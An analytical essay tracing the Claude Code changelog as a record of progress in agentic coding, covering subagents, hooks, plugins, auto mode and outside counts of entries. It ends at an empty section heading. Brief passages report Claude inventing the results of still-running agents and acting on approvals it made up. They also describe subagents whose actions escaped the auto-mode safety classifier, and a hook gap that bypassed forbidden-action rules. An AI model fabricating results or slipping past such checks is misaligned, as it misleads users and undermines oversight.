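# The Claude Code changelog as a record of progress in agentic coding

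## What the Claude Code changelog is and how it is published

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In it, a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Claude Code began as a tool for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic's *Claude Code* (2025), an early page of release notes, dates the research preview to 24 February 2025 and general availability to 22 May 2025. People can now also use the agent through a desktop app, code editors, a website and Slack.

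Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code, but it does publish a list of what changed in each version, in a file named CHANGELOG.md on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each bulleted line, or entry, describes a change, such as a new command, a bug fix or a different default. The list starts in the spring of 2025 and usually grows several times a week, so it appeals to people who want to know how fast coding agents have advanced. How much they can learn from it depends first on what Anthropic records there.

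### The model and the harness

Claude Code consists of a Claude model, which does the reasoning, and a harness, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as the layer that gives the model its tools and manages what the model sees. When a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, for example, the model decides to run the tests, reads the errors, looks for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The harness carries out each of those steps. It starts the command, asks for the user's permission where the settings require it, returns the output to the model, and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long for the model to hold. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly assigns prompts, tools, stored state and control flow to the harness.

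The changelog mostly records changes to the harness and mentions new models only briefly. Version 1.0.0 had two entries, one for general availability and one for the new models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Almost eighteen months later, on 9 November 2026, a single entry introduced Claude Fable 5.2, with its price and how much text it can take in at once. Neither entry described what the new models could do that earlier ones could not.

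That is a large omission for anyone using the changelog to measure progress. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that with the first model she read every permission prompt closely and often refused, and that each new generation of models let her hand over more of the work (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). A change of that sort takes up one line of the changelog, the same as a fix to how Claude Code opens the Emacs text editor.

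### A repository without the program

The file is in a GitHub repository, anthropics/claude-code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code, lists the repository's creation date as 22 February 2025, two days before the research preview. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, the repository's front page, has installation commands, a pointer to some plugins (installable bundles of extra features) and directions for reporting bugs. Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code* (2026), a security analysis from February, also found example settings, scripts for handling bug reports, a proprietary licence and a changelog that already ran to 1,677 lines, but no source code for the agent itself.

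Readers of an open-source project's changelog can check it against the code for errors and omissions, but nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude Code from its repository. Outsiders therefore rely on the changelog to learn how the program works. In its analysis, Agent Safehouse had to use documentation, examples and changelog entries to work out which tools the agent has and where it stores its settings, and marked whole sections as inferred. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts either, and Willison complained to the team that he has to intercept the program's network traffic to read them.

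The changelog is therefore the main official account of how the product changes, and there is little official material to check it against.

### Version numbers

A version number such as 2.1.335 has three parts, and nearly all releases increase only the last. The oldest release in the changelog is 0.2.21, from the research preview. Version 1.0.0 marked general availability. According to Agent Safehouse's timeline, version 2.0.0 brought a redesigned interface, an extension for the VS Code editor and a command for rewinding a session, while 2.1.0 was a smaller release whose main new feature was automatic reloading of skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks).

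Claude Code has stayed on version 2.1 ever since, reaching 2.1.39 by 12 February 2026 and 2.1.114 by 18 April. *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a page on the release-note collection service Releasebot, lists 2.1.335 as the latest version, first seen on 3 December 2026. Every new model from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2 arrived in a 2.1 release, so the major version number does not show how much the tool improved.

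Even a release that changes only the last part of the version number can break existing scripts. Version 1.0.22 renamed a field in the output that other programs read, which broke any script that looked for the old name. The documentation also skips some version numbers, going from 2.1.101 to 2.1.105 and then to 2.1.107, so subtracting one version number from another overestimates how many releases have notes.

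Users also don't all get a new version on the same day. Anthropic offers two update channels: "latest", the default, and "stable", which runs about a week behind and skips releases with serious faults. Even people on the same version may have different tools. For example, version 2.1.111 included a tool for PowerShell, the Windows command language, that Anthropic was still turning on for users gradually. Since November 2026, a setting has let users stop Claude Code from fetching "feature flags", the remote switches that control this kind of rollout.

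There is also a lag before release. According to Willison, Anthropic gives features to its own employees first and releases only those they keep using. Employees had auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions in place of permission prompts, from January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March. A changelog date therefore shows when outsiders could first use a feature, which may be months after it worked.

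### From the file to the reader

Anthropic's *Changelog*, the GitHub file, is the source for the other channels. It lists entries under a heading for each version, newest first, and has no dates.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the documentation's copy as it stood in April 2026, has the same entries, with a date for each version. By November the layout had changed, and Anthropic (2026) now sorts the longer releases by type of change and collapses long lists of improvements and fixes. This makes the page easier to read, but readers who don't open the lists will see mainly what is new and what works differently, and much less of what was broken.

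People who analyse the changelog have to choose a source for their dates. Fazzio explains in *What is this?* that his site takes the entries from GitHub and the dates from npm, the public registry that distributes Claude Code's versions and logs when each one appeared. (Anthropic now discourages people from installing the program through npm, but the registry still records release dates.) *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) took everything from the documentation page. The choice matters most for the earliest months, since the documentation dates 17 releases to 2 April 2025. There are smaller discrepancies later. Anthropic's early release notes announce the Claude Code SDK, a kit for building other programs on top of the agent, on 11 June 2025, but the dated changelog lists it in version 1.0.23, on 16 June. A five-day gap matters a good deal to anyone measuring the time between releases,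 though it hardly affects a history of the product.

GitHub also has a separate page for each release. Anthropic's *v2.1.153* is typical. It lists the entries, the time of publication (28 May 2026, 00:52) and the account that published it, @ashwin-ant. The account's owner may not have written the entries, and Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly who or what writes them. Claude is an obvious candidate, though this is a guess. Wu told Willison that Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, was landing 65% of her product engineering team's code changes by July 2026, and a team that works like that could easily have a model draft its release notes. It would be useful to know, because a model that summarizes every code change might well produce more entries, and longer ones, than an engineer who notes only the highlights.

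Users can read the notes inside Claude Code with the /release-notes command, which was added in version 0.2.37. All Things How, a site of software guides, describes the command's current form as a menu from which the user picks a version. Claude Code fetches the notes over the network, so they are unavailable to users who have turned off its non-essential traffic.

The weekly digest is the most selective channel. Anthropic (2026) picks a few features that it thinks will change how people work, adds demonstrations and sample code, and refers readers to the changelog for everything else. Its index goes back to March 2026. Each item has a range of versions and dates, which is useful for cross-checking release dates, but the digest is a poor guide to what the developers spent their time on. The summary for the week of 31 August 2026 covers versions 2.1.251 to 2.1.261 and leads with a new model,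 Fable 5.1. Version 2.1.251 had at least 64 entries, none of which appear in the summary.

Anthropic's notes for its wider developer platform leave Claude Code out altogether: Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* simply link to the GitHub file.

### Version 1.0.44 beside version 2.1.251

Version 1.0.44 came out on 7 July 2025 with four entries. One added a command for exporting a conversation. Two concerned MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. The last gave the Ctrl+Z key a new job and moved "undo" to Ctrl+U. The whole release takes 45 words to describe, about 11 per entry. It was not unusually short for its time: nothing Anthropic released between 3 and 30 July 2025 had more than nine entries. (Three days later, version 1.0.45 moved "undo" again, because Ctrl+U already did something else. Both moves count as entries.)

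Version 2.1.251, from the end of August 2026, looks like it came from a different kind of project. The first word of each entry roughly indicates its type.

| | 1.0.44 (July 2025) | 2.1.251 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 4 | at least 64 |
| New or newly supported | 3 | 5 |
| Changed | 1 | 9 |
| Improved | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed | 0 | 40 |

Most of the later entries are longer than 20 words and far more exact. In June 2025, a complete entry could read "Improved /mcp output". A typical fix entry in version 2.1.251 describes when a fault occurred and what it caused. For example, one concerns symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If something swapped a link after Claude Code had checked permissions, the agent could read or write outside the folder the user had approved.

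The subjects of the entries have also changed. The 2025 release, 1.0.44, is about one person typing at one terminal. Of the 64 entries in 2.1.251, around 25 deal with agents or sessions that run in the background, in the cloud, under the control of a phone, or as subagents, which are separate model sessions that take on part of a task. About ten more are for administrators at companies that use Claude Code, and cover things like spending limits and centrally managed settings. At least six close gaps in the permission checks or in the sandbox, the walled-off area where commands run. None of these subjects appears in 1.0.44.

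Part of the jump from 4 entries to 64 comes from changes in how the changelog is written, so it doesn't represent a sixteenfold increase in the pace of development. The notes for early releases combined an unknown number of fixes in a single line; versions 1.0.6 and 1.0.7 both end with "Bugfixes, UI polish, and tool reliability improvements". By 2026 each fix had its own entry. The changelog also covers more than it used to. In the autumn of 2026 it included labelled entries for the VS Code extension, cloud sessions, automated code review and Claude Tag, so some of the added length comes from neighbouring products.

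The fixes are harder to interpret. They show that people were using the software in many settings and that Anthropic was attending to the problems that arose there, but they also show how much went wrong. A tool that can run a dozen sessions at once has more ways to fail than a tool that runs one, so its changelog will grow faster even if its developers work no faster than before.

The length of a release's notes is not a reliable sign of its importance, even within a single year. Version 2.1.112, from April 2026, consists of one small fix. Version 1.0.60, from 24 July 2025, also has only one entry, which introduced custom subagents. In a simple tally of entries, it counts the same as one in 2.1.251 that stopped Claude Code from recommending a larger context window to people who already had it.

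## Features the changelog dates, from one session to many agents

Anthropic added custom subagents to Claude Code in July 2025. Over the next sixteen months, it repeatedly changed how one session can start others, extending the feature, capping it and sometimes reversing earlier changes. It reworked hooks, background tasks and plugins almost as often. The dated changelog entries for these four features give a fairly detailed history of how a program that one person watched in a terminal came to run many agents at once.

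### Subagents

Suppose a user asks why a payment test fails. The main session can call a tool, originally named Task and later Agent, with an instruction such as "find every place where the code rounds a currency amount". The harness starts a subagent with that instruction and its own set of tools. The subagent may read forty files, but it returns only a final report. The files therefore take up no space in the main session's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

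On 18 April 2025 Anthropic let the Task tool write files and run shell commands, so a subagent could make changes as well as look things up. Custom subagents followed on 24 July, letting users write a file that gives a subagent standing instructions for one kind of work, such as reviewing code for security holes. Six days later Anthropic let users choose which model each agent ran on and fixed a bug that had given agents unintended access to the tool for starting more agents.

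That autumn Claude took over some of these choices. Explore, a built-in subagent released on 15 October, searched the user's code with Haiku, a small and cheap model. From 27 October Claude could choose a subagent's model itself, or resume an earlier subagent.

Anthropic released agent teams as a research preview on 5 February 2026. In a team, one session leads other sessions, which can message each other while they work. Anthropic warned that teams use a lot of tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for). Users had to turn the feature on with an environment variable, and still had to do so in June, when Anthropic removed the separate step of creating a team.

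Dynamic workflows, available from 28 May 2026, allowed work on a much larger scale. Claude writes a script that starts dozens to hundreds of subagents, according to Anthropic's digest for that week. If a user asks for the same change in several hundred files, the script can assign the files to subagents without going through the main session for each one. From 1 July, all subagents ran in the background by default, which some users already had because Anthropic had been rolling it out gradually.

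Anthropic has changed its approach to nesting, where subagents start subagents of their own, several times. In July 2025 it treated nesting as a bug. On 10 June 2026 it made nesting a feature, up to five levels deep. On 17 July it limited each session to 200 subagents, to stop "runaway delegation loops", and on 21 July it allowed only 20 to run at once and turned nesting off by default. It restored nesting on 24 July, to a depth of three, and removed the limit of 200 on 7 August.

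Nested subagents launched on 10 June, but for a few days in July the default settings allowed no nesting. Anthropic gave a reason for the caps but didn't explain why it brought nesting back.

Background agents also made new kinds of mistake possible, and the fixes for them would have made little sense for the Claude Code of early 2025. One entry, from 15 July 2026, concerns Claude making up the results of agents that were still running. A week earlier, Anthropic had added a statement to each notification that background tasks send to the model, saying that no human has typed anything, to stop Claude from acting on approvals it had invented. In September, Anthropic began labeling subagents' reports as such, because Claude could otherwise mistake text inside a report for the session's own instructions.

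### Hooks

A hook is a user-defined command or check that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session. A user can write "never edit the old migrations" in the project's instructions, but the model may fail to apply that instruction or apply it incorrectly. The harness runs a hook whether or not the model follows its instructions.

The documentation's copy of the changelog omits the launch of hooks. Its heading for the 30 June 2025 release has nothing under it, but Anthropic's *Claude Code Release Notes* (2025) shows that Anthropic launched hooks that day and thanked the people who had discussed the idea on GitHub. Hooks first appear in this copy on 3 July, in an entry that splits an existing hook event in two. At least three other headings on the page are also empty (1 May 2025, 21 October 2025 and 7 February 2026).

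For example, a team can use a hook to block edits to its database migrations, the files that record past changes to the database's structure. The team writes a short script and attaches it to PreToolUse, the event just before Claude uses a tool. When Claude tries to edit a file in the migrations folder, the harness pauses and sends the script the event's name, the working directory and the edit tool's inputs, including the file's path. The script checks the path and blocks the edit, either by exiting with code 2 or by returning a decision in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The harness then cancels the edit and tells Claude why, and Claude can write a new migration instead.

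Anthropic built this in stages. It added the event's name to the hook's input on 3 July 2025 and the working directory on 19 July. From 23 July a hook could pass the decision to the user. From 8 October it could also rewrite the tool's inputs, so the team's script could send the edit to a different file.

The protection has gaps because Claude can also change files with shell commands, so a hook that runs only for the edit tool will miss some changes. Since March 2026 users have been able to attach a condition that limits when a hook runs, for example to files under a certain folder. On 18 July Anthropic narrowed how some of these conditions match. A condition for "migrations/**" now covers only a folder at the top of the working directory. If a team keeps its migrations deeper in the project, its old hook would stop running for those files until the team changed the pattern.

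Anthropic was responsible for other gaps. Until version 2.1.110 in April 2026, a hook that answered a permission request could rewrite the request, and Claude Code did not check the rewritten request against the user's own list of forbidden actions, according to the fuller copy of the notes that Anthropic published that month. Until November 2026, an action went ahead if the hook itself failed, and developers who build on Claude Code's software kit had no option to block it.

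By the end of August 2026, the changelog entries named about thirty events to which users could attach hooks. The list now roughly shows what Claude Code does without being asked each time. Many of the events were added soon after another feature. TeammateIdle came a day after agent teams, and PermissionDenied came about a week after auto mode. PreModelSwitch, added on 28 August, lets a hook block a model change or ask the user to confirm it.

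### Background tasks

Some commands run until somebody stops them. One example is a development server, which lets a programmer try out a website on their own machine. An agent that waits for such a command to finish gets stuck. On 7 August 2025 Anthropic added a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl-B, that moves a running command into the background so that Claude can carry on working and check the output later.

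At that point the user had to notice the problem. From 15 October, Claude Code automatically moved slow commands to the background when they reached their time limit, instead of killing them. In December, background commands and agents became able to wake the main session with a message, so Claude could start a long test run, work on something else and come back when the tests had finished.

In 2026 whole sessions began to run in the background. Agent view, released on 11 May, lists a user's sessions on one screen and shows which are running, which have finished and which need an answer. The same release added /goal, a command that keeps Claude working until it meets a condition the user sets.

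The /loop command, added on 7 March 2026, schedules a prompt to repeat, for example to check a deployment every five minutes, but it works only within a session. In mid-April Anthropic introduced Routines, which run in the cloud, so the user's computer can be off. They start on a schedule, after a GitHub event, or when another program calls them.

Anthropic had trouble deciding how much freedom background work should have. Background agents used to stop and ask when they finished a piece of code. From 1 July 2026, they would publish the code and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. By 4 August they were to open one only if the task called for it. Time limits changed even faster. On 3 September Anthropic removed a one-hour limit on commands that subagents had started. On 29 September it gave background commands a default limit of 30 minutes, and on 2 October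 it restricted that limit to unattended sessions. These three entries in a month were in a sense rapid development, but much of the work went into finding a setting acceptable to users.

### Plugins

By the autumn of 2025, a team might have had subagents, hooks and connections to outside tools, all in files that each colleague had to copy. Plugins bundle these files so that one command installs them. Anthropic released the plugin system on 9 October 2025, then released an update the same day because the /plugin command did not work in one version of the program.

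The launch included marketplaces, which are catalogues of plugins, often kept in a code repository. A project's settings can list the marketplaces its team uses. Companies later got controls over which marketplaces their employees could add.

Plugins then came to resemble the package systems programmers use to share code, and had the same kinds of security problems. From January 2026, a marketplace could tie a plugin to an exact version of its code, so that its author's later changes would not reach users unnoticed. In April, plugins could include programs for Claude to run. By May, Claude Code refused to disable a plugin that another one needed. In July, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let the values of a plugin's options inject shell commands, and in September it stopped npm plugins from running their own scripts during installation.

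The command "claude plugin eval", from 11 September 2026, is more unusual. A plugin's author writes test cases or has Claude Code draft them along with grading rules. According to Anthropic's digest, Claude Code then runs the cases with the plugin, scores the results, and can compare them with a baseline that has no plugin. This sort of comparison would show whether a change to the harness helps, but the entry includes no results from Anthropic's own plugins.

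Since 1 October, plugins can also contain "mods", which change Claude Code's behaviour more deeply. One built-in mod has a second agent watch the session and point out things that Claude or the user might miss. Claude can also write mods, and since 9 November these switch on without asking the user when the session is in auto mode. Since the same date, mods can use tools without a permission prompt, even where the user has set a rule to ask, but rules that forbid an action still apply.

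### Auto mode as the default

In auto mode, a model called a classifier allows or blocks each of the agent's actions, and the user hears about the exceptions. Anthropic released auto mode to the public in March 2026 as a research preview. People on the Max plan could use it with Opus 4.7 from 16 April, and those on the cheaper Pro plan could from May. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 28 September Anthropic extended this to every plan and provider, for users who had not chosen another mode. By then Anthropic had renamed the old "default" mode "Manual".

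The changelog seems to have no entry for auto mode's launch in March or for the August default. The first mention appears to be a 27 March entry about the wording of a message for people whose plan did not include auto mode. The weekly digest is the better source for what may be the largest change in how people use Claude Code.

Until 15 June 2026, the classifier did not review subagent launches, so a subagent could request an action that the classifier would have blocked. A few days later, Anthropic made auto mode block several commands that discard unsaved work, unless the user had asked to discard it.

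The entries show a change in the user's job. In the spring of 2025, a person sat with one session and approved its steps. By the autumn of 2026, a new session started in auto mode with its subagents in the background, and the user could monitor a dozen such sessions from one screen. Users could run Claude Code without supervision much earlier, since a bug fix from 2 June 2025 mentions an option to skip all permission prompts. The main change was to the default. The changelog has no figures on how many people kept that default, and some of them may still read every edit.

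### New models in the same releases

The models also changed during this period, so the features above may not explain the whole shift. The log runs from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with at least fourteen other models in between. On at least four days, Anthropic released a new model together with a large change to the harness. The log's model dates need care, because Sonnet 4.5 seems to have no launch entry and first appears on 30 September 2025, in a note that two cloud platforms would not switch to it by default.

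| Date | New model | Change to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Agent teams, and automatic memory of earlier work |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Dynamic workflows, and shorter standing instructions for the newest models |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Nested subagents on by default, to a depth of three |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Auto mode as the default on every plan and provider |

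If a team got more done in June 2026 than in May, the reason could be Opus 4.8, the workflows, the shorter instructions, or some combination of them. The dates aren't enough to tell which. Testing whether a change to the harness improves results requires holding the model fixed.

The same model could also behave differently from one month to the next. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic set Opus 4.6 to medium effort by default for Max and Team subscribers. The effort setting limits how much the model reasons before it answers. In April Anthropic raised the default to high, first for Team users and two weeks later for Max users. Someone who compared Claude Code in March and May might have seen better work without a new model or feature.

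Sometimes a better model makes part of the harness unnecessary. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a to-do list to help it stay on track. On 14 August 2026 it removed the list for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and newer models, presumably because they could keep track of their work without it. Users can restore the list by setting an environment variable.

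## What outside readers learn by counting and interpreting entries

The changelog's dates show when features arrived, but not how fast the work was going. Several outsiders have tried to measure that by counting entries. AR opened the changelog to read about one new feature and ended up graphing all of it. He counted 5,132 entries across 385 versions from 2 April 2025 to 3 September 2026. April 2025 had 56 entries in 27 versions, and August 2026 had 735 in 28.

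That works out to about 2 entries per version at the start and 26 at the end. AR was most struck that the number of releases per month hardly changed while the number of entries in each release grew thirteenfold.

### A better baseline than April 2025

Seventeen of April's 27 versions are dated 2 April, and they hold 35 of the month's 56 entries. Anthropic was almost certainly filling in the log with releases from the preceding weeks, not releasing 17 versions in a day. AR points this out but still uses the 27 when he compares months.

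Without that date, April has only ten versions, all from 17 April onwards. The later months in Anthropic's dated copy are a more reliable baseline. The last row below is AR's count.

| Month | Versions | Entries | Entries per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, without 2 April | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| May 2025 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| June 2025 | 24 | 74 | 3.1 |
| July 2025 | 23 | 83 | 3.6 |
| August 2026 | 28 | 735 | 26.3 |

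Releases more than doubled between May 2025 and August 2026, but most of that rise came in June 2025. August 2026 had only slightly more releases than June 2025, so AR's steady rate may well hold from then on. Measuring growth from July 2025 also reduces the increase in entries from thirteenfold to about ninefold.

The growth was also uneven. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a site that tracks the file in English and Japanese, counted 564 changes in 22 releases over the four weeks to 29 April 2026, or about 26 per release, the same as in August. The notes for a typical release therefore grew about sevenfold between July 2025 and April 2026, then were about the same length in August.

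The number of releases is steady because the Claude Code team tries to release a public version every weekday, as Adam Wolff, an engineer on the team, said in a conference talk (Wolff, in *Engineering at AI Speed*). A team on that schedule will put out a similar number of versions each month however much work goes into them. AR found releases on 258 days, including 27 Saturdays and 6 Sundays. The other 225 were weekdays, about three in every five. The schedule seems to have held into the winter. Version numbers rose by 75 in the three months to 3 December 2026, when Releasebot first recorded 2.1.335, so there were at most an average of 25 releases a month.

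### Release rates of other coding agents

More than twenty releases a month is a lot for most software but fairly ordinary for a coding agent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source agents on GitHub from March 2025 to February 2026. The agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the VS Code editor. The researchers left out Claude Code because its source is closed.

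Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) did include it in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, their study of what coding agents send to their models. They took the list of releases from npm and counted only stable ones, meaning those with a plain three-part version number, up to 24 August 2026. The weekly rates in the last column are approximate because the study gives only the month of each agent's first release.

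| Agent | GitHub releases to February 2026 (per week) | Stable npm releases to August 2026 (per week) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 716 (18.0) | 930 (about 15) |
| Codex | 518 (12.4) | 175 (about 2.5) |
| Gemini CLI | 330 (10.3) | 192 (about 3) |
| Qwen Code | 288 (10.0) | 120 (about 2) |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 (1.5) | not counted |
| Claude Code | not counted | 494 (about 6) |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 518 releases by February on one count and 175 by August on the other. Most of the 518 must have been test versions. The same is true of Qwen Code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found 288 releases of it on GitHub, but 43 stable versions on npm when they chose versions to test.

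The ranking depends heavily on whether test versions are counted. Codex comes second, well ahead of Gemini CLI, when they are included, but it falls behind Gemini CLI when only stable versions count, and Claude Code takes second place. Claude Code also has test versions, but outsiders never see them. According to *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025), the team was making 60 to 100 internal releases a day in September 2025, and about one public release a day. Counting the internal releases would put Claude Code far ahead of every other tool in the ranking.

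Release rates are also a poor measure of how much work a team does. VS Code's developers made 47.9 code changes a day over the study period, more than the developers of any of the five agents, but they put about 421 changes into each release, compared with about 13 for OpenCode.

AR's count of 385 logged versions and the npm count of 494 versions cover different periods, so the difference of 109 is not an exact count of releases without notes. The npm count goes back to February 2025 and includes versions older than 0.2.21, where the changelog begins. AR's count runs ten days longer, to 3 September, and includes logged versions that the npm count could not, so 109 is probably too low. An exact figure would require matching the two lists version by version.

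### Sorting entries by type

AR also sorted the entries by their opening verb. In July 2025, 41% of them started with "added". By mid-2026 that share had fallen to between 6% and 10%, while "fixed" had started at least 56% of entries every month since February.

Anthropic listed more additions in August 2026 than in July 2025, even though they made up a smaller share of the entries. In July 2025, 41% of the 83 entries were additions, or about 34. In August 2026, the share was 6% to 10% of 735 entries, or between 44 and 74 additions. The number of fixes grew much faster over the same period.

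The share of fixes in the changelog probably overstates how much of the team's time they took. In the five open-source agents, where Ben Sghaier and colleagues could examine the code changes themselves, roughly 30% of the changes were bug fixes. The comparison is rough because those are different products and a code change is a different unit from a changelog entry.

The percentages also depend on the sorting rules. Only 11 of the 83 entries from July 2025 begin with "Added". Another 15 have the word after a label, as in "Hooks: Added a PreCompact hook". To reach 41%, AR's program must also count other wordings, perhaps "New". Entries the program can't place go under "Other".

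*Claude Code Changelog* also labels entries automatically, but it files several bug fixes as new features, including one about pasted text losing its newlines and another about images sent to newer models. The program may be matching the letters "new".

The community site that pairs GitHub's entries with npm's dates gets around this by having Claude classify each entry. Claude assigns it one of 17 subjects, such as hooks or permissions, and a type: feature, improvement, bug fix or breaking change. It also judges the size of the change (minor, moderate or major) and who it is for, such as people typing in a terminal or company administrators. Claude's instructions include rules for borderline cases and five worked examples.

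Claude is unlikely to mistake "newlines" for a new feature, so the types and subjects are probably fairly good. The sizes are harder to trust because Claude judges them from an entry's wording, without seeing the code. One of the worked examples rates a threefold cut in memory use as "major" because users would notice it, but a programmer can sometimes make such a change in a few lines. The list of subjects also has no category for newer products such as Claude Tag. Because the site labels an entry only when it is new or its wording changes, labels from different months may come from different Claude models.

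The site's description of its method includes no comparison of Claude's labels with human ones. Such a check is feasible. When Paixão and colleagues sorted sentences from agents' instructions into categories, two of them labelled the same sample independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Until somebody does the same for the changelog, Claude's labels are useful for finding all the entries on a topic such as hooks, but they are weak evidence that changes got bigger or smaller over time.

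### Readers who select

Other readers pick out the few entries that matter to them. Oikon, a developer who posts regularly about Claude Code, followed the changelog through 2025 and counted 176 updates by the end of December (Oikon, 2025, *Following Every Claude Code CHANGELOG Throughout 2025*). He singled out eight things, including custom subagents, skills, plugins and the /context command, which shows what is filling the model's context window. Another was the Opus 4.5 model, which he credits with bringing back users who had left for Codex.

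Another was plan mode, in which Claude describes its intended steps before it edits anything. Oikon says that Anthropic added it silently in June 2025. The changelog is consistent with this, since its first mention of the feature seems to be a 24 June entry that reads, in full, "Improvements to plan mode". Anyone counting entries would miss the launch of a feature that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Oikon he uses at the start of almost every task.

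Despite his close reading, Oikon wrongly doubted that Anthropic would ever support AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that several rival tools share. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude Code was reading that file in projects without Anthropic's own equivalent. The handbook makes more practical use of version numbers. It was checked against version 2.1.246 in August and 2.1.322 in November, and it marks each correction with the release that changed the behaviour.

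In the spring of 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a complaint from the writer Dean Ball that Anthropic was releasing features too quickly for users to keep up (*Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*). Cherny replied that things really are that much faster now. Mowshowitz sided with Anthropic, arguing that Ball could ignore the patch notes and leave the new features to early adopters.

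In the next instalment, Mowshowitz merged the series back into his weekly newsletter, citing a "slower pace of news" (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8*). He mentioned more than 60 reliability fixes in one week and more than 50 the week before, and added that "it's not worth trying to keep track." He listed about eight changes to Claude Code. The changelog was growing by about 140 entries a week in April.

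Both can be true, because fixes add entries to the changelog but are rarely news. Mowshowitz also wrote that people now took it for granted that coding agents were good and were busy using them, so the slowdown partly reflected what his readers needed to hear. Any lull was short, since agent view and dynamic workflows both came out that May.

Anthropic's weekly digest doesn't always show which changes are important either. Its summary for 29 June to 3 July 2026 lists the move to background subagents along with /radio, which plays lo-fi music.

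### Why the entries multiplied

AR thinks agents do a good part of the work while a human presses the button. Anthropic's staff say much the same. Wolff put the share of production code written by or with Claude at 90%. In December 2025 Cherny said he had landed 259 pull requests in thirty days, with Claude Code writing every line (Willison, 2025). A few months later, in a podcast interview that Versolexis transcribed, he cited 10, 20 or 30 a day and a 200% rise in productivity per engineer. Cherny is describing his own product, and a pull request can be tiny, but the trend he describes is plausible.

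Most code changes probably never get their own changelog entry. At the 10 to 30 pull requests a day he reports, Cherny alone would land 300 to 900 a month, while the whole changelog for August 2026 has 735 entries.

Much of that code also replaces other code. Cherny's 259 pull requests added about 40,000 lines and removed about 38,000. Wolff says the team released a version that stored conversations in a database, then withdrew it within about two weeks. An entry from 2 May 2025 that made "db storage" optional may be the changelog's only trace of this.

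The team grew as well. Orosz reports about ten engineers in July 2025 and around a dozen that September, with hiring under way. Across Anthropic, he says, pull requests per engineer rose 67% while the number of engineers doubled, which would mean more than three times as many pull requests in total. If the Claude Code team has since doubled in size, which is only a guess, and each engineer's output has tripled, as Cherny's 200% increase implies, the team would make six times as many changes. That would account for much of the ninefold growth in entries.

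Automated maintenance may explain why so many of the new entries are fixes, since a team that constantly looks for faults will find more of them even as its software improves. According to Fortune (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic had Claude running routines that repeatedly improve the codebase, and it had a security product that scans for vulnerabilities on a schedule. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* adds that Claude now checks code for style, bugs and missing tests, while humans review the parts that need expertise.

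The remaining explanations concern the changelog itself. Its writers now give separate lines to fixes that they used to group together, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the growth comes from that. The effect of covering more products is easier to see. Of the 18 additions Anthropic listed for 6 November 2026, eight concern the Claude apps gateway, a server that companies use to manage their developers' access to Claude, and one concerns Claude Tag.

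One day in November is a small sample. But if the share was similar in August, only 22 to 37 of that month's additions were to the coding agent itself, compared with about 34 in July 2025.

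## What tests of the software reveal that the changelog does not

Entry counts measure only what Anthropic decided to write down. Outsiders can also install old versions of Claude Code from npm and look at what they do. Paixão and colleagues did this with every stable version from February 2025 to August 2026 and recorded what each one sent to the model.

The term "instruction stack" refers to the instructions and tool definitions that the harness sends with the user's request. A tool definition contains the tool's name, the inputs it accepts, and a plain-English description of when and how to use it.

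### What Claude Code sends with a prompt

The researchers ran each version in an empty folder inside a fresh container, a sealed-off environment with nothing left over from earlier runs. They gave every version the same prompt, "I AM THE USER PROMPT". Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but the researchers redirected them to their own server, which saved the first request meant for the main model. This worked for 493 of the 494 versions.

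Over the eighteen months the request grew 2.3-fold. By August 2026 it was 74,078 characters long, and the researchers' sentence made up 0.03% of it. The definitions of 20 tools took up 77%, and the system prompt, where people usually look to find out how an agent works, took up 13%.

The description of one tool, Workflow, was 19,290 characters long, about twice the length of the system prompt. The changelog introduced dynamic workflows in a single entry. The description restricts the tool to cases where the user explicitly asks for many agents to work together, but Claude Code sent the description even though the researchers' prompt asked for nothing.

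Across the five agents in the study, only 29% of new versions changed an instruction or a tool, and five to ten versions of each agent accounted for half of all the text its developers rewrote. A month with 28 releases may therefore give the model very little new guidance, and a single release can replace most of the guidance it already has.

The captures also go back further than the changelog, and the earliest captured version could already hand work to a subagent. The other four agents gained this ability between June 2025 and March 2026. Three of those agents launched only in June or July 2025, so Claude Code's lead partly reflects its early launch.

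Some of Anthropic's wording spread to OpenCode, a rival agent. In June 2025, 87% of the sentences in OpenCode's instructions matched Claude Code's. By August 2026, at least 95% of the sentences in each agent's instructions appeared in none of the other agents' instructions.

### Changes missing from the log

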